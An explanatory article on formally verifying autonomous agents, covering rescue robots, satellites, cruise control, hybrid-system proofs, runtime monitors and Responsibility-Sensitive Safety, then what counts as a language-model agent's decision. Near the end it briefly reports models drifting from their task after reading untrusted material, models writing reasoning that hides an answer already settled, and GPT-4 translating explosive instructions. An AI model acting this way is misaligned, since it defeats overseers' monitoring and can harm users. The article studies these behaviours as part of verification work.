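The second robot lifts rubble. Dennis and colleagues checked the two robots separately. They proved that if the searcher believes it has found someone, it will eventually believe it has sent a message to the lifter. They also proved that if the lifter believes it has received such a message, it will eventually believe the human is free. If the lifter receives every message the searcher believes it has sent, the two results imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that person is free. Checking the robots separately keeps each search small, since the checker doesn't have to combine every state of one robot with every state of the other.

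This lifter concludes that the human is free because it has moved some rubble. A more careful lifter would continue until its sensors showed that the area was clear. The verifiers could not prove that the careful lifter ever believes the human is free, because the area might never be clear. They proved instead that if it believes there is a human at a certain place, it will eventually either intend to free the human or believe the human is free. To prove the original result, they had to assume that a lifter that intends to free the human will eventually believe the area is clear.

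A verifier can therefore prove less about the careful robot, even though most people would rather have that robot dig for them. It is easier to prove that an agent will eventually believe something good if the agent forms beliefs on little evidence, so a verifier who reports such a proof should also state what evidence the agent needs before it forms the belief.

### Satellites in formation

The grid was only a demonstration, but the satellite program came from a separate project on controlling spacecraft. Its programmers didn't write it with verification in mind. A group of satellites in low Earth orbit had to move into formation. Each satellite had thrusters along three axes, and each thruster had a spare fuel line in case the first one ruptured.

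Dennis and colleagues ran the checker on a laptop and report the following results for a single satellite. The number of states is how many distinct situations the checker had to build, each combining a program state with a stage in checking the formula.

| Result | Thrusters that could fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and moving succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding the middle position | None | 33 | 10 s |
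| If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding the position or that a thruster is broken | x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If planning, moving and switching fuel lines succeed and no fault forces the agent to give up, it eventually believes it is holding the position | x only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

"Planning succeeds" means that whenever the agent asks for a plan, it eventually believes it has one. "Moving succeeds" means that whenever it carries out a plan, it eventually believes it has arrived. The first result assumes both, so the main thing left to check is that the agent asks for a plan and carries it out.

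The second result took so much longer because the agent could receive eight different inputs instead of two, which allows up to 256 combinations each time the inputs change instead of 4. The second result is also weak, since an agent that believes a thruster is broken satisfies it without ever reaching its position. The third result is stronger because it requires the agent to cope with the fault, but it covers only faults in the x thruster. When the verifiers tried to include the other two thrusters, the search became too large to finish in a reasonable time.

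The assumption about fuel lines is also weaker than it sounds. It requires that after switching lines, the agent eventually stops believing that the thruster is broken. The abstraction layer automatically withdraws this belief after a short wait, then restores it when the next readings come in if the pressure is still too low. The assumption can therefore be true even when the repair has failed.

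The best evidence for the method is that it found errors in a program that its developers had already tested. They had run the program in simulation, where a "gremlin" caused hardware failures at chosen points, and on physical satellites in a test facility, where they could push the satellites off course by hand. Model checking then showed that the agent had no suitable plan for what to do if, after giving up the manoeuvre, it learned that a thruster was broken, or if it learned that a thruster it had repaired was broken again. Testers could have staged either sequence of events, but they would have had to think of it first. The developers added the missing plans.

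The study also covered a leader that assigned positions to four other satellites. The verifiers proved that the leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions, and that a satellite reports holding its position only if it believes it is doing so. The leader can therefore rely on a report to reflect the satellite's belief, but that belief may be wrong. These proofs do not cover corrupted messages, malicious satellites or, to save time, broken thrusters.

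To get from belief to outcome for a single satellite, we must also assume that the agent really is holding the middle position whenever it believes it is. Someone who knows the sensors would have to establish this. The verifiers also admit that probably no one can guarantee that every plan succeeds, and they suggest replacing that assumption with a probability.

### A car that keeps its distance

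In the third case, another team had already done the proof about the physical world. Sarah Loos, André Platzer and Ligia Nistor had used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars with adaptive cruise control never collide if they follow certain rules. One rule allows a car to accelerate freely only when it is a safe distance behind the car in front. That distance must be long enough to prevent a collision even if the rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes as gently as the model allows, while the front car brakes as hard as it can.

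Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that does more than follow this rule. It tries to reach the speed limit, responds to the driver's pedals and, in a second version, changes lanes according to the British Highway Code. They wanted to know whether the extra goals could ever lead it to break the rule. They proved

□(A accelerate → B safe),

which means that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. They proved similar formulas for changing lanes to the left and to the right. If the agent's belief is also true whenever it accelerates, the car follows the rule that Loos, Platzer and Nistor required.

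The real-world outcome then depends on whether "safe" is calculated correctly, which the verifiers assume. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, one behind the other. The rear car can accelerate by 2 metres per second every second, has a reaction time of one second and can count on slowing by at least 6 metres per second every second. The front car can slow by up to 8. In the worst case, the rear car travels 31 metres before it brakes and another 85 while braking, while the front car stops after 56. The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 60 metres. A programmer who forgot the reaction time would calculate about 19 metres. The formula about the agent would still be true and its proof would not change, but the cars could crash.

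Dennis's overview uses the same kind of agent to show how assumptions about the surroundings affect a proof. The property to be proved was that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. With every combination of inputs allowed, the check covered 4,906 states and took 32 minutes. Dennis's group then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This reduced the check to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes.

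The verifiers then removed the part of the program that overruled a driver who accelerated dangerously. The property no longer held for every combination of inputs, but it still held under the assumptions, because assuming a sensible driver excluded the situation in which the program was now defective. A runtime monitor can check such assumptions while the car is driving, and in a simulated motorway test it detected a driver who broke them.

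### No bad news and good news

Dennis and colleagues present □B¬bad as the main formula of their method, but AJPF can check only the weaker □¬B bad, which an agent with no information also satisfies. In AJPF's property language, B must be followed by a single atomic statement, such as "broken(x)" or "at(0,0)", so "not" can come before B but not after it. None of the properties they check in the paper has the form □B¬bad.

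A verifier who wants the stricter requirement can introduce a positive statement such as "safe" and require the agent to believe it, as in the cruise-control property. The choice of requirement also affects what the verifier must assume about the world to draw conclusions about outcomes.

| Proved about the agent | Extra premise for □¬bad | What the premise rules out |
|---|---|---|
| □¬B bad | □(bad → B bad) | Dangers that the agent doesn't notice |
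| □B safe | □(B safe → ¬bad) | False reassurance |

The two forms differ most when a sensor stops working. If a satellite's pressure readings stop arriving, the agent never gains the belief "broken" and carries on as if the thruster worked. If a car stops receiving the signal that its distance is safe, the abstraction layer withdraws the belief "safe" and the car brakes. Requiring a positive belief such as "safe" is therefore better for a machine that can stop without creating a new danger.

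But naming a belief "safe" doesn't ensure that the agent has any evidence for it. Gwendolen programs can contain rules that draw conclusions from what the agent doesn't believe. The rescue robot, for example, concludes that the area is empty unless it knows of a square that it doesn't believe is empty. This works as long as someone has told it about all nine squares, but a robot that knew of no squares would immediately conclude that the area was empty. A programmer could also write a rule that the agent believes "safe" whenever it doesn't believe "bad", which would make the two requirements equivalent. Judging a proof about "safe" therefore requires reading the rules that produce the belief.

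### Keeping the agent small

Michael Fisher, a co-author of much of this work, describes its main limitation in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He says that such an agent's rules remain fairly easy to understand as their number grows, but that the proof methods don't scale as well. The aim is therefore to keep the agent as small as possible and use other methods for the rest of the system.

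Someone then has to combine the results. Dennis's overview describes this for platoons, in which cars follow one another closely behind a lead vehicle with a human driver. The team used AJPF to show that a car never starts to join the platoon unless it believes it has received the leader's permission. AJPF's property language has no clock, so they used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing, to show that if a car receives permission, the car that will be behind it has already made room. Dennis combines the two results to conclude that no car starts to join before there is room. This conclusion holds only if a car that believes it has received permission really has. A forged message could cause a car to believe this falsely, and the car could then start to join before there is room.

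The proof for one part of a system can also cover less than that part's contract. For a rescue rover, the team wrote an assume-guarantee contract for the agent that chooses where to go. The contract requires the agent to head for the charging point if and only if it needs to recharge, and otherwise for the place with the strongest heat signal. The team used AJPF to prove this only for particular positions built into the test environment, although the contract covers positions in general.

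*Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (Dennis and Fisher, 2023) is a textbook on this approach. Its first part covers system architectures, Gwendolen and the verification of agents. In the book, a separate agent with explicit beliefs and goals still makes the key decisions. This separation also makes it possible to work out what would happen if a language model were added to the system.

The language model could supply the agent's beliefs, for example by reading messages from a ground crew and choosing from the fixed list of inputs. A proof that covered every combination of those inputs would still hold, because it already allows for false ones. The model's mistakes would affect only the premises that connect beliefs to the world. If the model instead wrote new plans, the agent would no longer be the program that the verifier had checked. Dennis and colleagues anticipated this problem for agents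 that learn plans or receive them from others, and hoped to guarantee that an agent stays within certain bounds whatever plans it acquires. Without such a guarantee, someone would have to run the checker again before the agent used a new plan. For the satellite with three fallible thrusters, one check took more than an hour.

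## When can a physical outcome be proved?

Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved that cars with adaptive cruise control never collide in a mathematical model that combines the controller with the motion of the cars. Because the model includes that motion, the proof is about outcomes. To rely on it for cars on a road, an engineer must also show that they move as the model describes.

### Decisions and motion in one model

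A common way to model a hybrid system is a hybrid automaton, a diagram of states, each with its own equations of motion. A model of a simple car has one state for accelerating and one for braking. As Dennis and colleagues explain, flow conditions describe how quantities such as speed change within a state. An invariant condition, such as "the speed is below the limit", must stay true while the automaton is in that state, and the automaton has to leave the state when the condition fails. Jump conditions set the starting values in the next state. To verify the automaton, a model checker calculates which speeds and positions the car could reach in each state, then carries the values it could have on leaving that state into the next one.

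Platzer describes the same kind of system with a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary programming with differential equations. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) defines six constructs:

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Gives x the value e |
| `?Q` | Continues only if Q is true |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | Lets x change according to the equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
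| `α ∪ β` | Runs either α or β |
| `α; β` | Runs α, then β |
| `α*` | Repeats α any number of times |

Several of these deliberately allow more than one outcome. An equation can run for any length of time, and `∪` allows either branch, because nobody knows exactly what the car in front will do. A proof has to cover every possible outcome.

Differential dynamic logic is a language for statements about hybrid programs. The formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of the program α, and P → [α]Q means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run. The theorem prover KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, proves such formulas by breaking the program into smaller parts. To prove [α ∪ β]P, for example, it proves [α]P and [β]P separately. It continues until only statements about real numbers remain, and a computer can in principle always decide whether those are true. Researchers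 have used the prover on ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) reports earlier proofs about lifts and surgical robots.

### Stopping before an obstacle

A car is driving towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 metres per second per second (m/s²) and accelerate at 2 m/s², and its controller makes a new decision at least every 0.5 seconds. We want to prove that it never drives into the obstacle. Let v be the car's speed, d the clear road ahead, b its braking, A its acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. The hybrid program is:

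```
( (?room; a := A  ∪  a := −b);
  t := 0;
  {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 and t ≤ ε} )*
```

In each round, the controller brakes or accelerates, but it may accelerate only if the test "room" succeeds. A clock then starts from zero, and the car moves according to the equations for at most ε time units. The condition v ≥ 0 means a braking car stops and doesn't roll backwards.

The remaining task is to define "room". A car that brakes immediately needs v²/(2b) to stop, which at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 400/10 = 40 metres. But a car with 41 metres of clear road may not accelerate, because it might then be half a second before it can brake. The clear road it needs is as follows:

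1. While accelerating for 0.5 seconds, it covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres.
2. Its speed is then 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 metres per second.
3. To stop from that speed, it needs 21²/10 = 44.1 metres.
4. It therefore needs 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres before it may accelerate for one more interval.

In general, "room" means

d ≥ vε + ½Aε² + (v + Aε)²/(2b).

The proof relies on a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every round preserves. Here it is v² ≤ 2bd, which means the car could still stop in time if it braked now. We assume this is true at the start. While the car brakes, v² and 2bd both fall at the same rate, 2bv, so the inequality remains true. The car accelerates only if the test shows that enough road will be left after a full interval, and if the interval is shorter, the car will be slower and have more road left. The condition therefore holds through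 any number of rounds. Since v² is never negative, d can't be negative either, so the car never drives into the obstacle.

The proof covers every combination of speed, braking, acceleration and interval, whereas the rescue robot's proof covered a single grid of nine squares. It also requires little trust in the software, because the part of KeYmaera X that could make a false proof look valid is under 2,000 lines long. However, the prover normally relies on outside programs for the arithmetic.

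### Why the decisions are usually left out

The program lets the controller brake or accelerate for any reason, provided it applies the test before accelerating. The proof therefore covers a cautious controller, a reckless one and a neural network. A verifier can also combine this proof with one about an agent's decisions, as in the cruise-control study.

Verifiers often leave out the agent's decisions because they have no practical way to include them. Dennis and colleagues give several reasons why hybrid automata are poorly suited to complex decision-making. The values with which a car enters one state depend on how it left the previous state, so a checker can't examine part of the automaton on its own. The best-known tools also accept only simple inequalities as conditions, so a decision that depends on several facts has to be written as a chain of extra states, each with its own copy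 of the equations of motion. The checker may have to calculate reachable speeds and positions separately for every combination of the agent's beliefs.

Theorem proving avoids some of these problems, and hybrid programs can express more complicated conditions. But Dennis and colleagues consider the language too low-level for complex decisions, and they describe the proofs as slow work that requires specialists. *Toward Structured Proofs for Dynamic Logics* (2019) adds that safety is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. A person may have to help the prover, for instance by suggesting a loop invariant.

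Many verifiers therefore replace the decision process with an arbitrary choice among its possible results. A property that holds for every possible choice also holds for the one the controller actually makes. However, this method can raise false alarms, which Dennis and colleagues call "false negatives". If an agent never accelerates near a school but the model allows it to accelerate anywhere, the checker may find a collision outside the school that could never happen. The verifier then has to add the agent's rule to the model as a test, like "room", and prove separately that the agent follows it.

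### Brakes that are weaker than the model

Suppose the road is wet and the car brakes at 4 m/s², but the controller still assumes 5 m/s². The car had exactly 54.35 metres of clear road when it started accelerating, and it has just accelerated for half a second.

| | Braking at 5 m/s² (model) | Braking at 4 m/s² (reality) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while accelerating | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Distance needed to stop from 21 m/s | 44.1 m | 55.125 m |
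| Total | 54.35 m | 65.375 m |

The car needs about 11 more metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9.4 metres per second (34 km/h). The proof is still correct, but it applies only to cars that brake at 5 m/s², which this one doesn't. The controller also followed its rule, so a decision-level guarantee that it never accelerates without believing there is room would have held.

Platzer makes the same point with a bouncing ball. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and a valid proof shows that the ball never rises above the height from which it fell. Repeating the proof with the ball renamed "car" would not make any car safer. Someone has to show that the model describes the right object, and a proof about another model can't show this, because that model would need the same justification.

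### Checking the model while the system runs

*Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) observes that developers can't confirm assumptions about a component's surroundings until they know what those surroundings will be. It recommends proving the guarantee before deployment and monitoring the assumptions afterwards. Developers also need to check that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations, because the software that delivers inputs may convert them into another format.

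ModelPlex, part of KeYmaera X, derives monitors from a verified model and proves them correct. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors or brakes. In the braking example, it would allow a command to accelerate only if there was enough room, and would otherwise replace it with braking. A model monitor checks from successive sensor readings whether the system moved as the equations allow.

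For a braking car, the equations imply that

2b × distance covered = (old speed)² − (new speed)².

If the car with weak brakes slows from 21 to 19 metres per second in half a second, it covers 10 metres. The left side is 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, but the right side is 441 − 361 = 80. The readings don't fit the model, so the monitor raises an alarm. Platzer derives a similar equation for the ball, and any real ball violates it because it loses speed when it bounces.

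A car that braked at 6 m/s² would also violate the equation, although braking harder is harmless here. A better model would require braking of at least 5 m/s², and its monitor would raise an alarm only if the left side was larger than the right.

Imprecise sensors make detection harder. After half a second of braking at 4 m/s², the car is only 12.5 centimetres farther along and 0.5 metres per second faster than the model predicts. A monitor that allows for larger measurement errors than these will miss the problem at first, but a stricter one will raise false alarms. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to uncertain sensor readings.

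ModelPlex's conditions use exact real numbers, but a processor has to round them. VeriPhy turns the monitors into machine code through a chain of proofs, so that rounding and compilation do not invalidate the result. The resulting program checks and corrects the commands of an unverified controller, and reports when the physical system departs from the model.

ModelPlex monitors motion, and Dennis, Fisher and others have developed a similar method for assumptions about what information reaches an agent. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) write these assumptions as a "trace expression", a description of the order in which events may occur. An event is an action by the agent, or the arrival or withdrawal of a belief. From this description they generate both the model of the agent's surroundings used in model checking and a runtime monitor,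 so the monitor checks exactly what the proof assumed.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the monitor on the version of the cruise-control agent that relied on drivers to accelerate only when it was safe. In the simulator, a driver could break this assumption and crash the car. The monitor recorded an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. The researchers describe the system from then on as in an "unverified state", because the proof no longer covered what the car did.

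Such assumptions can make a proof possible. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a simulation of the Curiosity rover on Mars. When every combination of inputs was allowed, the checker ran out of memory. With nine assumptions, it finished in 51 seconds. One assumption was that the rover never believes its mast is both open and closed. Another was that an order to open the mast leads the rover to believe it is open. In the cruise-control study, the monitor took about half a millisecond per event, however long it had been running.

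This monitor observes only the agent's beliefs and actions. If the mast jams and a sensor reports this correctly, the agent never forms the expected belief, and the monitor can detect the failure. If the mast jams but the sensor reports that it is open, every event matches the assumptions and the monitor detects no failure.

### After the alarm

When a monitor detects a failed assumption after deployment, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human, switching to a failsafe system, or having the system reassess whether it is safe. In the braking example, none of these would prevent the collision if the alarm came only once the car was braking. After half a second of braking, the car has 34.1 metres left and needs 45.1 to stop. A human driver would need time to react, and the failsafe would probably be to brake, which the car is already doing. The car might be able to steer around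 the obstacle, but the proof doesn't cover steering.

Even so, the car should continue to brake. Braking reduces its speed from 21 to 9.4 metres per second before it hits the obstacle, which removes 80 per cent of its kinetic energy. A monitor can also warn other vehicles and record which assumption failed. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a robot monitor that lists every violated assumption, which matters because weak brakes and a faulty sensor call for different responses.

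An earlier alarm would help much more. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, suggest that cars could occasionally apply their brakes to check that the brakes still work as expected. Suppose the car did this 100 metres from the obstacle and measured a deceleration of 4 m/s². The controller could then use 4 instead of 5 in its test and stop accelerating at 65.4 metres. This would need no new proof, because the existing one holds for every value of b.

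The new guarantee holds only if the car already satisfies v² ≤ 2bd with the new value. At 20 metres per second, that requires at least 50 metres of clear road. A monitor can therefore switch a system from one proved model to another, as long as the system still meets the second model's starting condition at the time of the switch. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) reports that runtime monitoring preserved safety in more situations than the original assumptions covered.

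### Shields and control barrier functions

The controller monitor enforces the invariant v² ≤ 2bd by blocking any command that could break it. Two other widely used techniques enforce invariants of the same kind. One is the shield, a component, often built from a finite model, that determines which actions leave the system able to stay safe and replaces any others. Engineers use shields in reinforcement learning so that a program can learn by trial and error without trying dangerous actions. Platzer describes a verified version for physical systems, which restricts the learning program to safe actions and, when the system leaves the conditions that the model describes well, steers it back towards them.

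A control barrier function is a quantity h that is zero or more as long as the system is safe. For the car, h = 2bd − v² would do. The controller must choose its acceleration so that h never falls faster than αh, where α is a constant that the designer selects. As h approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. For the car, this gives

a ≤ αh/(2v) − b.

At 20 metres per second with 54.35 metres of clear road, h is 143.5. If α is 1 per second, the acceleration can be at most −1.4 m/s², so the car must brake gently where the earlier rule would let it accelerate. The usual theory also assumes that the controller adjusts acceleration continuously, so a controller that decides every half second needs an extra margin. If both techniques relied on the same wrong value of b, both would let the car with weak brakes hit the obstacle.

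### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a real road, the obstacle is usually another vehicle with its own driver. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, developed a set of rules for this situation called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins by arguing that no car can be guaranteed never to be in an accident. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked.

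"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" rejects test driving as sufficient evidence of safety. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

RSS instead promises that the car will never cause an accident. It gives a mathematical reading of the duty of care in negligence law, based on five rules:

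- don't hit anyone from behind;
- don't cut in recklessly;
- don't insist on the right of way when others fail to give it;
- be careful where visibility is poor;
- avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the minimum distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car will then brake at b_min or harder, while the front car will brake at no more than b_max.

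Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the rear car again has a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s². If the front car were stationary, the rear car would need a gap of 54.35 metres, as before. But the front car is moving, and if it brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 400/16 = 25 metres before stopping, so the rear car needs a gap of only 54.35 − 25 = 29.35 metres. The 60-metre gap between two motorway cars in the cruise-control example follows from the same formula.

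When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response". It must start braking at b_min or harder by the end of its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or drive backwards. They extend the approach to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. If every road user kept the rules and stayed within the assumptions, there would be no accidents, a result they call "utopia". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds formal proofs that the safe-distance conditions are optimal.

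RSS thus stands between a guarantee about decisions and a guarantee that nobody gets hurt. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to its logic, describes RSS as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions. A car can follow the rules using only its own measurements and the agreed limits, without predicting what other drivers intend. If it follows them, a theorem about collisions applies.

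The theorem assumes that those measurements are right. Mobileye aims for zero failures in the "driving policy", which chooses what the car does, and separately aims to make perception errors as rare as possible. Under that division, the Cruise taxi's mistake about where it had hit the pedestrian would be a perception error, and a perfect driving policy would not have corrected it.

### Choosing the limits

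The numbers in the formula are assumptions about other people's cars. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car following at 29.35 metres is 5 metres short of the room it needs. The rear car crashes even though it followed every rule. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake much harder than about 9.8 m/s², but that some on public roads probably can.

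If a designer set b_max very high to be safe, the required gap would approach the 54.35 metres for a stationary car, and traffic would no longer flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others. Mobileye likewise says regulators should define "reasonable risk", because a car that allowed for a child running out from behind every parked vehicle would block the street.

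Road conditions make the choice even harder. Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, where the front car has good brakes and grip. The rear car needs 40.5 metres if it also brakes well, but 695.3 metres if it is on ice. Keeping the longer distance on a dry summer day would be impractical. Hills and bends also affect braking, and conditions can change while a car is slowing down, for example if the front car stops on cleared road and the one behind slides on ice.

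Koopman and colleagues also found a case in which the formula gives the wrong answer, and they give a corrected formula. The original compares where the two vehicles come to rest, but they may collide before then. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is approaching a lorry at 20 m/s, and the lorry starts braking at 4 m/s², the hardest it can. The car continues at the same speed for half a second and then brakes at 10 m/s². The car needs 15 + 45 = 60 metres to stop and the lorry needs 50, so the formula gives a safe gap of 10 metres. But the car is faster for the first two and a half seconds and gains 17.5 metres on the lorry in that time. With a gap of 10 metres, it hits the lorry in less than a second. The original proof is valid, but it assumes that the rear vehicle's braking is weaker than the front vehicle's maximum braking, so it doesn't cover this case.

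To handle changing conditions, they propose dividing them into many narrow sets, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving a safe distance for each. The car would then estimate which set it was in, using evidence such as the temperature or recent rain. The proofs remain exact, but it is uncertain whether the car has chosen the right set. If it chooses "dry" on an icy road, it is relying on a false assumption, like the car that assumed its brakes were stronger than they were. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded the study and employed Weast, so the study was not independent of Mobileye.

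Weast also chaired an effort at the standards body IEEE to turn RSS into a technical standard, as part of a vice president's job at Mobileye, according to the company's *Responsibility sensitive safety gains traction worldwide*. Mobileye still presents RSS as one of the principles behind its self-driving technology. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA uses that technology, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*. Popa (2026), in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, describes Mobileye's plan to operate driverless taxis itself in an American city. As the operator, Mobileye would have to deal with any crash involving its taxis, whether or not they caused it.

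## What counts as the decision of a language-model agent?

When Dennis and colleagues verified the agents for satellites and cars, the checker could look up every belief and goal in the program's data. A language model consists of billions of numbers, none of them labelled "goal" or "belief". The model generates text, and the software around it carries out any tool calls in that text. A tool call is a request to run a function, such as one that deletes a file or issues a refund. Anyone who wants to guarantee this agent's decisions must first say which part of this process is the decision.

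Suppose an online shop uses a language-model agent to handle complaints, and a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken. Four things could count as the agent's decision.

| Candidate | In the kettle case | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To treat the customer fairly, or just to close the complaint | Nobody directly, but researchers can infer it from behaviour or from activity inside the model |
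| Written reasoning | "The photo shows a crack, so a refund is due" | Anyone with access to the model's full output |
| Stated plan | Look up the order, check the photo, refund the price, write to the customer | Anyone who receives the plan |
| Tool call | A request to refund £40 for that order | The software that carries it out |

### Goals inferred from behaviour

Even if nobody can look up an agent's goal, we may be able to infer it from what the agent would have done in other circumstances. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention this way, saying roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, they assume it always picks the action with the highest expected utility (EU), meaning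 the best average result according to its own beliefs and values.

More exactly, an agent that performs action a intends to affect the outcomes O if they belong to a set O′ that meets two conditions. First, for some alternative action a′,

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O′ fixed as a would have left it).

First, if the outcomes in O′ were assured anyway, the agent would have no reason to prefer a. Second, no smaller part of O′ passes the same test. The definition allows O′ to be larger than O because an agent may have several motives, none of them sufficient alone. A donor might give money to help people, impress friends and pay less tax, but keep the money if giving achieved only one of these aims.

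*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) adapts this definition and illustrates it with an insurance fraud. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −30, and his regret about the car is worth −5, so the fire is worth 65 to him overall. The table shows what leaving the garage alone would be worth to him if some of the fire's effects were going to happen anyway.

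| Assured without a fire | Value of lighting no fire | At least 65? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The payment | 100 | Yes |
| The loss of the car | −5 | No |
| Both | 95 | Yes |

Bob intends to get the payment, because he wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The payment and the car together meet the first condition but fail the second, since the payment alone is enough.

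The two definitions agree here, but they differ when chance is involved. Lightning might, for example, strike the garage that night, and if it did, the insurer would pay Bob double whether or not he lit the fire. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, Bob intends to bring about the double payment, because it is the best result he considers possible. Yet he has no influence over lightning, and he lit the fire to get the ordinary payment. Ward and colleagues correct this by considering each set of circumstances separately. By their definition, Bob intentionally causes the ordinary payment if there is no lightning, but doesn't intentionally cause any payment if there is.

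Neither definition counts the loss of the car as intended, so a guarantee that an agent never intends harm would permit Bob's fire. The rule Fisher, Dennis and Webster proposed would forbid it, because Bob believes the fire will lead to something bad. Lawyers have a separate term, indirect intent, for side effects that are almost certain. The new definitions are therefore better for identifying what an agent is trying to achieve than for limiting the damage it may knowingly do.

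Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on how the modeller describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a person who diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. The person intends the collision, but intends the man's death only if the modeller treats the collision and the death as a single fact rather than two. Similarly, an agent might delete a folder of photos to free disk space. Whether it intends to destroy the photos depends on whether the modeller treats "the folder is gone" and "the photos are gone" as one fact or two.

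These formulas need a list of the agent's beliefs and values, and nobody has one for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of their definition, which makes the outcome certain in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that this version gives the same answers as the main definition if the agent chooses optimally however the situation changes, and alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was close enough to this ideal to be tested this way.

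In one test, GPT-4 had instructions to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana first. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because the sentence that assured the outcome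 also named the explosive.

Goals inferred in one setting can also predict behaviour badly in another. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The program seemed to be pursuing the coin, but when researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A second program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. A guarantee about inferred goals therefore depends on which situations the researchers tested. For the kettle agent, they would need to test cases in which treating the customer fairly and closing the complaint require different actions.

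### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A method called TaskTracker compares activations before and after a model reads untrusted material, such as a web page, and uses a simple classifier to detect whether the model has drifted from its task. It also works on types of attack not in its training data. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers can't use such methods on models that another company hosts, because they have no access to the activations.

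A guarantee of this kind would mean that the classifier found no sign of drift. That is a statistical judgement with some rate of error, unlike looking up an entry in a Gwendolen program. But activations can contain information that the model's text leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of "Reasoning Theater", which used activations to show that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

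### Written reasoning

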